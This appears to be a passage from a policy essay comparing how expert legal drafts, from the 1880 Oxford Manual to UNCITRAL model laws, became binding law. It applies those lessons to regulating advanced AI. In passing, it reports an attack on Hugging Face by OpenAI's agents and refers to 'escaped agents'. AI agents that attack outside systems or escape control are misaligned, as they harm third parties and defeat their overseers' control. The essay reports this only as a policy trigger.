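But Liivoja also calls that definition the most stubborn question in the field, nine years after the second edition of the Tallinn Manual. Experts on autonomous weapons could probably all agree that people must keep enough control to comply with the law, since governments accepted roughly that in September. They would be much less likely to agree on whether someone must check each target.

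## What separated the drafts that became law, and how advanced AI compares

Fourteen of the 22 entries in the table below have become binding on somebody, at least in part. Several took less than a year, and one took 54 years. The table shows how many years each text took to go from finished draft to step 2 (used as authority), step 3 (enacted, made a treaty or accepted as custom) and step 4 (enforced against an unwilling party), counted as the difference between calendar years. A dash means that the text skipped the step or has not reached it, or that no date is known.

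| Text | Drafter | Official mandate | Effect | Who bears the cost | Who can apply it | Years to steps 2 / 3 / 4 | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Manual, 1880 | Private society | No | Restrains | Armies | Governments, later war crimes courts | – / 19 / 66 | 4 |
| Air warfare rules, 1923 | Government-appointed jurists | Yes | Restrains | States with bombers | No court at the time | 40 / 54 / 80 | 4, in part |
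| Section 402A on products, 1964 | American Law Institute | No | Restrains | Manufacturers | State supreme courts | – / 2 / 2 | 4 |
| Article on necessity, 1980 | International Law Commission | Yes | Both | States in an emergency and those they harm | International courts, arbitrators | – / 17 / 19 | 4 |
| San Remo Manual, 1994 | Private institute | No | Restrains | Naval powers | Defence ministries | by 7 / – / – | 2 |
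| Electronic commerce model law, 1996 | UNCITRAL | Yes | Permits | Hardly anyone | Legislatures | – / 2 / by 18 | 4 |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, 1999 | Uniform Law Commission | Yes | Permits | Hardly anyone | State legislatures | – / 0 / by 6 | 4 |
| UCITA on software licences, 1999 | Uniform Law Commission | Yes | Permits | Software customers | State legislatures | – / 1 / – | 3, in two states |
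| Transboundary harm articles, 2001 | International Law Commission | Yes | Restrains | States with hazardous industries | International courts | 10 / by 14 / 14 | 4, in part |
| Electronic signatures model law, 2001 | UNCITRAL | Yes | Permits | Governments that supervise certifiers | Legislatures | – / 0 / – | 3 |
| Electronic communications convention, 2005 | UNCITRAL | Yes | Permits | Hardly anyone | Governments | – / 8 / – | 3 |
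| Tallinn Manual, 2013 | Experts invited by a NATO-accredited centre | No | Restrains | States that hack | Foreign ministries | 6 / – / – | 2 |
| Transferable records model law, 2017 | UNCITRAL | Yes | Permits | Hardly anyone | Legislatures | – / 1 / – | 3 |
| Definition of an AI system, 2019 | OECD | Yes | Neither | Nobody directly | Legislatures | – / 2 / – | 3 |
| Uniform acts on self-driving cars and personal data, 2019 and 2021 | Uniform Law Commission | Yes | Both | Companies and their customers | State legislatures | – / – / – | 1 |
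| Proposals on autonomous weapons, 2021 | Red Cross (ICRC) | In general terms | Restrains | Advanced armies | A conference that needs consensus | 5 / – / – | 2, in part |
| Digital assets amendments, 2022 | Uniform Law Commission | Yes | Permits | Some creditors | State legislatures | – / by 3 / – | 3 |
| Chinese AI bills, 2023 and 2024 | Scholars | No | Both | AI companies | National legislature | – / – / – | 1 |
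| Automated contracting model law, 2024 | UNCITRAL | Yes | Permits | Users of faulty AI agents | Legislatures | – / – / – | 1 |
| California report on AI, 2025 | Governor's panel | Yes | Restrains | Large AI developers | State legislature | 0 / 0 / – | 3, in part |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent chairs | Yes | Restrains | AI model developers | AI Office | 0 / – / – | 2 |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Nonprofit | No | Restrains | AI companies and leading states | Nobody yet | – / – / – | 1 |

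### Permission and restraint

Seven of the eight permissive rules became binding, with a median wait of one year, but only five of the ten restraints did, with a median wait of up to 14 years. A country that recognises electronic contracts benefits even if its neighbour doesn't recognise them, whereas an air force that stops bombing cities is worse off if its enemy continues.

The label can mislead, though. UCITA permitted software publishers to enforce their licences, which meant binding their customers, and only two states enacted it.

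Making rules optional also helps committees agree. Block-Lieb and the sociologist Terence Halliday found that UNCITRAL delegations often settled objections this way. In talks on a treaty on sea transport, the United States insisted that shippers be able to contract out of many otherwise mandatory rules, as American law already allowed. Many delegations objected. The Americans won over a group of African states by accepting higher limits on carriers' liability. They wanted those states' support partly because each would count towards the twenty ratifications the treaty needed.

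Every permissive text in the table came from a drafter with an official mandate, so the mandate may explain some of their apparent advantage over restraints. Among texts with a clear mandate, seven of eight permissive texts and three of four restraints became binding. In this small sample, restraints with government backing took longer to become binding but were not much less likely to do so.

### Official mandates

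Twelve of the 15 texts with a clear mandate became binding, compared with two of the other seven. Sivakumaran's *The Influence of Teachings of Publicists on the Development of International Law* offers a reason. Using examples and judgments, it compares bodies empowered by states, private expert groups and individual scholars, and argues that courts can trace an empowered body's text back to states. One example is a handbook on refugee status that the UN refugee agency published in 1979 at governments' request. The handbook was not binding, but a British judge gave it "high persuasive authority", partly because the refugee convention obliges states to cooperate with the agency.

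Some of the difference is due to timing. Governments ask for drafts on subjects where they already intend to act, as California's governor did after vetoing an AI bill, so a mandate partly reflects existing demand. Three of the seven texts without a clear mandate date from 2021 or later and have had little time to become law. Sivakumaran would count the Red Cross as an empowered body, because governments have given it a general role in developing the law of war. By that classification, three of the five restraints with a mandate became binding, compared with two of the five without one.

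There are exceptions. Governments ordered the 1923 air rules but never ratified them, while section 402A spread across the country in a decade without a mandate. Sivakumaran sees no "appreciable reason" why some private groups have changed the law and equally distinguished ones have not. But he thinks it helps if a group has real expertise, members from many regions and a procedure that lets interested governments comment. The Tallinn group improved its regional mix and its consultation with governments for its second edition, but governments still disagree about its definition of an attack.

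### Somebody ready to use the text

The drafts that took effect fastest all had an institution or legislator ready to use them. State supreme courts were already hearing claims over defective products, a California senator had a bill in progress, and the EU's AI Act gave its code a legal role before the code was written. The 1923 jurists had no court to apply their rules and no government willing to ratify them.

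Drafters who cannot press governments to act can sometimes work with a body that can. In January 2003 the World Bank announced its own principles on corporate insolvency, although its staff had spent more than three years in an UNCITRAL group writing a guide on the same subject. Block-Lieb recounts that the dispute lasted over a year and reached the top of both institutions. They agreed to publish the two texts side by side, and the Bank would assess countries against them in its regular reports. The Bank's lending gives it a means of pressing governments that UNCITRAL lacks.

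A waiting body is no guarantee, as the fate of the uniform act on self-driving cars shows.

### Uniformity and its opponents

Sometimes governments badly need common rules. Block-Lieb's *International Commercial Law and Innovation in Global Digital Markets* recounts that in the 1850s, a telegram crossing a European border had to stop while clerks translated it into the next country's system. Governments signed a tangle of bilateral treaties, then met in 1865 to agree on a common system.

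Ribstein and Kobayashi found that American states tend to adopt uniform acts in areas where uniformity is worthwhile. They also found that the Uniform Law Commission proposes many acts in areas where it is not, and that states adopt some of these because of the commission's influence. Enactment therefore does not prove that a uniform rule was needed.

Whether a draft becomes law may depend more on what the first country to adopt it gains than on what every country eventually gains. This is probably why laws on electronic contracts spread faster than laws on electronic bills of lading.

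Opposition from organised groups that stood to lose explains the failures better than uniformity does. Trade associations of film studios, record companies, newspapers and broadcasters criticised UCITA's early drafts, as did librarians and the Federal Trade Commission. In 1999, before any state had voted, Kobayashi and Ribstein warned that many states might reject or rewrite the act, particularly since the American Law Institute had withdrawn its support. They also expected a uniform law on such fast-changing transactions to do more harm than good.

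Weaker groups left out of the drafting can hinder a draft in the legislature too. *Law for Sale* reports that only five states had enacted the 1974 Uniform Consumer Credit Code by 1996. It also records a complaint that the drafters of commercial law paid too much attention to organised business and too little to consumers, and that the resulting unbalanced statutes ran into difficulty in the legislatures.

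But opponents can stop a draft only if they notice the threat and have a venue where they can block it. Manufacturers were well organised in 1964 but saw nothing alarming in section 402A. Meta noticed the EU code and refused to sign it, but the duties behind the code were already law.

### Restating and proposing

The idea that restating existing law works better than proposing new law fits international courts, which need to find that states already accept a rule. It doesn't fit legislatures, which can enact new rules, as they did with UNCITRAL's mostly new rules on electronic messages. Section 402A proposed a new rule in the form of a restatement, and judges adopted it faster than almost any true restatement of international law. Success rates for restatements also overstate the experts' influence. When a court enforces a rule that was binding before the experts wrote it down, they may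 have contributed only convenient wording.

Drafts have done best when a body could apply them immediately, no organised group could block them, and somebody wanted the rule badly enough to ask for it, though no single explanation covers every case. The model law on automated contracting meets only the first two conditions, and no country appears to have enacted it.

### The drafts nobody remembers

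These 22 entries are a poor sample of everything experts have drafted, because most are well known, and drafts usually become well known by having some effect. Nobody keeps a list of the manuals that went unread. The Uniform Law Commission is unusual in having a full list of what it has produced, and most of its early acts were adopted by only a few states.

Research on influence has the same bias. Jalloh gives nine examples of tribunals relying on the work of scholars and private groups such as the Institute of International Law, but they come from a search of judgments, which cannot turn up drafts that no judge used. The number of drafts is also growing. UNCITRAL alone went from three texts in the 1970s to 25 in the 2010s, according to Block-Lieb, and they compete for the same legislatures' attention. The true success rate for expert drafts is probably far below 14 in 22.

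Even when a draft's rules become law, it is hard to tell who deserves the credit. A judge may decide a case first and then ask a clerk for a footnote, as Sivakumaran points out, or may absorb an argument from a book and never cite it. Matching wording can also mislead, because two texts can draw on the same earlier one. According to Jalloh, Francis Lieber's code for the Union army formed the basis of both the 1874 Brussels declaration and the Hague Conventions. Some of what the Hague rules share with the Oxford Manual may therefore come from Lieber.

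Occasionally an article's influence can be traced clearly. In 1986 William Fenrick, a Canadian military lawyer, published an article on exclusion zones at sea. He later joined the San Remo group. The group's rapporteur on the subject said he shared Fenrick's view, and its commentary repeats passages of the article almost word for word. The group's work then passed into national military manuals.

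Shared drafting errors would be the best evidence that a country copied a model law. If a country enacted the two errors in the Commonwealth's model law on digital trade, that would prove copying, because it would be very unlikely to make the same mistakes independently. It would not prove that the country would have had no such law without the model.

### Limits on a few powerful developers

The most ambitious AI proposals would restrain a handful of companies and the states that host them. Rules for bombers faced a similar problem in 1923, when the governments with the most to give up were also those whose consent mattered most. Block-Lieb says the United States and China are both reluctant to join any initiative on international rules for AI, and thinks such rules may be nearly impossible if the United States obstructs them. Her earlier study of UNCITRAL found that the Americans always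 got what they most wanted, even in dull subjects like secured lending.

Advanced AI also has few developers, which makes binding rules easier to achieve. A model law on contracts needs dozens of legislatures to adopt it, but California and the EU can each reach most of the leading Western AI companies with a single statute. Neither can do much about a Chinese laboratory that does not sell in its market, or about a model that an army builds for itself.

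### Secrecy and proof

In most of the cases that reached step 4, the party with a reason to complain already had the evidence. For example, a seller has the buyer's email, and a man injured by an exploding beer keg has his injuries and often the remains of the keg. Nicaragua could see the road that Costa Rica was building along their border river.

A training run leaves no comparable trace outside the company. California learned of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents because OpenAI chose to make it public. Secrecy between states is a bigger obstacle, because customary international law cannot develop from practice that other governments never see.

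The rule therefore has to include verification, with inspectors who have a right of entry, as in MIRI's draft. None of the permissive texts needed inspectors, which is probably the greatest difference between AI restraints and the drafts that spread quickly.

### Courts

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot hear a claim against a company. A treaty on AI would need its own procedure for settling disputes, which states would have to accept in advance. Governments removed compulsory arbitration from the articles on state responsibility, even though much less was at stake.

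In national courts, by contrast, an American physically injured because of an AI system can already sue its developer, and the judge will need a rule whether or not experts have offered one. In this respect, AI compares well with defective products in 1964. But courts act after the harm is done, and damages are a poor remedy for the kind of accident MIRI fears, because it might leave no survivors to compensate.

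### Definitions that age

The Institute of International Law defined the boundary in a river in 1887, and judges could still use the definition 112 years later. The OECD's first definition of an AI system lasted four years, and numerical limits may become outdated even sooner.

UNCITRAL has written two model laws on much the same subject, and the first has proved more durable. Under the 1996 law, the test is whether people can read a message again later, which still works for applications nobody had imagined then. Block-Lieb reports a common criticism of the 2001 law on signatures, that its drafters centred it on one encryption technology and excluded simpler ones, and says this has been offered as a reason for its limited spread. The lesson for AI is that a law should state the purpose of a rule and let an agency change any numbers in it. California's experts advised this, but its legislature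 declined to do it.

### How much time is there?

The "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's "'I was seriously wrong'" (November 2026).

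If those forecasts are roughly right, a restraint that waited the median time would arrive about a decade too late. The waits in the table also exclude drafting time, which was six years for the San Remo Manual and 45 years for the articles on state responsibility. UNCITRAL listed the legal obstacles to computer records in 1985 and, by Block-Lieb's account, dealt with the last of them in 2025.

Only two of the restraints in the table were quick enough from start to finish. California's experts took about nine months to write their report, and the legislature acted within another four months. The EU's code took about as long to write and came into use three weeks later. Both drafts supported a law or bill that politicians were already determined to have.

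The forecasts may be wrong. The AI Futures Project forecast much later dates until recently, and could postpone its current ones. Even if advanced AI arrives ten years later than forecast, most international restraints would still be late, but courts and legislatures would have ample time. AI can also help to write a draft faster, but it does less to speed up the slow parts: negotiation, ratification and the wait for a suitable lawsuit.

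### Is it worth drafting now?

One argument for expert drafting is speed, since a private group needs nobody's permission to begin. A small private group finished the Newport Manual while the official update of the San Remo Manual was stalled. But writing the text is seldom what delays a rule. MIRI wrote a detailed treaty without waiting for any government, and it has made no progress toward adoption because no government wants it.

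A better argument is that a finished draft gives officials a common text in a crisis. Hungary and Slovakia could both base their arguments about their dams on the International Law Commission's article on necessity, so neither had to invent a test or accept the other's.

Drafters prepare for the crisis they know. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* traces how the 2007 attacks on Estonia shaped the Tallinn Manual long after the project had expanded to cover peacetime. The second edition has nearly 250 pages on the law of armed conflict and about 30 on human rights. One rule specifically protects the computers of medical units in war, while the rule on human rights says only that people have the same rights in cyberspace as elsewhere, and a government lawyer may read that vagueness as freedom to act. A treaty inspired by this summer's attack on Hugging Face could be just as lopsided, covering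 escaped agents in detail and everything else only briefly. Drafters could partly correct for this by preparing short texts for several kinds of emergency.

The safest argument for drafting is that it produces shared definitions, as the spread of the OECD's wording shows. Any later restriction will need a definition, though sceptics are right that a definition alone restrains nobody.

Critics, however, warn of premature rules. Block-Lieb is not troubled by this. She says that when commercial law got ahead of the technology, markets "simply engineered around the law" and made it irrelevant. That is reassuring when the worst outcome is an unused type of signature, but alarming for a safety rule, which is supposed to prevent such workarounds. A more useful response is to set a review date for the rule and give someone the power to revise it.

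The question of **capture** is harder to answer. Block-Lieb and Halliday collected attendance records for three UNCITRAL projects and found that very few of the great many people who came kept attending.

| UNCITRAL project | People who attended | Regular attenders |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate insolvency | 545 | 28 |
| Sea transport | 903 | 50 |
| Secured lending | 739 | 30 |

Only about twenty delegations in each group attended regularly and kept sending the same people. Nearly all the national delegations among them came from OECD countries. No consumer organisation took part in the work on insolvency or lending. Block-Lieb adds that much of the real bargaining took place at dinners and in private meetings of experts, which ran in English without interpreters. France proposed stricter written procedures in 2009, but the resulting rules confirmed the existing practice.

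AI has similar problems. A 2021 study by Roxana Radu of a dozen national AI strategies, which Block-Lieb quotes, found that company representatives were "often driving in the drafting process". But taking part in drafting does not prove control, and controlling a committee does not guarantee that legislatures will adopt its draft, as the software publishers behind UCITA discovered. Model developers also did not keep compulsory outside evaluation out of the EU code. Still, few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies or used to, so drafters cannot solve the problem of company influence just by inviting more independent experts.

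The last objection is that soft texts give **an appearance of regulation**. Block-Lieb concedes that high-level principles may be "mere window dressing" and an excuse to avoid harder work, though she thinks binding treaties can be too. Governments that wanted to ban some autonomous weapons spent years on a text whose bans mostly repeated existing law.

She replies that a modest text can serve as a checklist for later work, as the 1985 recommendations did. California offers some support. After its weak law failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face, politicians there returned to the stronger measures they had dropped. But forty years is a long time to work through a checklist, and nobody can know whether a stronger law would have passed if the weak one had not. On balance, the objection is strongest where a text has no deadline and no one is responsible for the next step.

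### Where to spend the effort

| Part of AI governance | Closest cases | Prospects for an expert draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting under an existing statute | EU code, California report | Good, and quick enough to matter |
| Definitions | OECD definition | Good, with frequent revision |
| Contracts made by AI agents | UNCITRAL's 1996 model law, Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Good once expensive disputes create demand |
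| Liability for injuries | Section 402A | Fair; courts are ready, but business groups are watching |
| Military use of AI | San Remo and Tallinn Manuals | Fair as guidance, poor for new limits |
| Caps on training and international inspections | 1923 air rules, MIRI's draft | Poor until the leading states want them |

The most valuable work for experts is probably spelling out what existing laws require. Statutes in California and the EU already require large developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, and officials have to decide what counts as an adequate test or a reportable near miss. Experts can answer those questions in months, and a regulator can use the answers immediately. Legislatures have already decided to impose these duties, though companies will still contest what the duties require.

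Liability is less certain, because there are still few decided cases to restate. Drafters might do better to publish narrow rules for the disputes most likely to come first than to wait for a complete set. A group drafting a military manual could probably agree on how existing law applies to a targeting system, and several defence ministries would use the result, but including a ban on targeting people would not make that ban binding.

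Caps on training are the hardest case because the United States and China do not want a limit, and better drafting will not change that. Some preparation would still be worthwhile in case they change their minds. It would take time in a crisis to settle the technical questions of how inspectors would count chips and how a company could prove what it had trained without revealing its methods. The treaty articles around them would be much easier to write.
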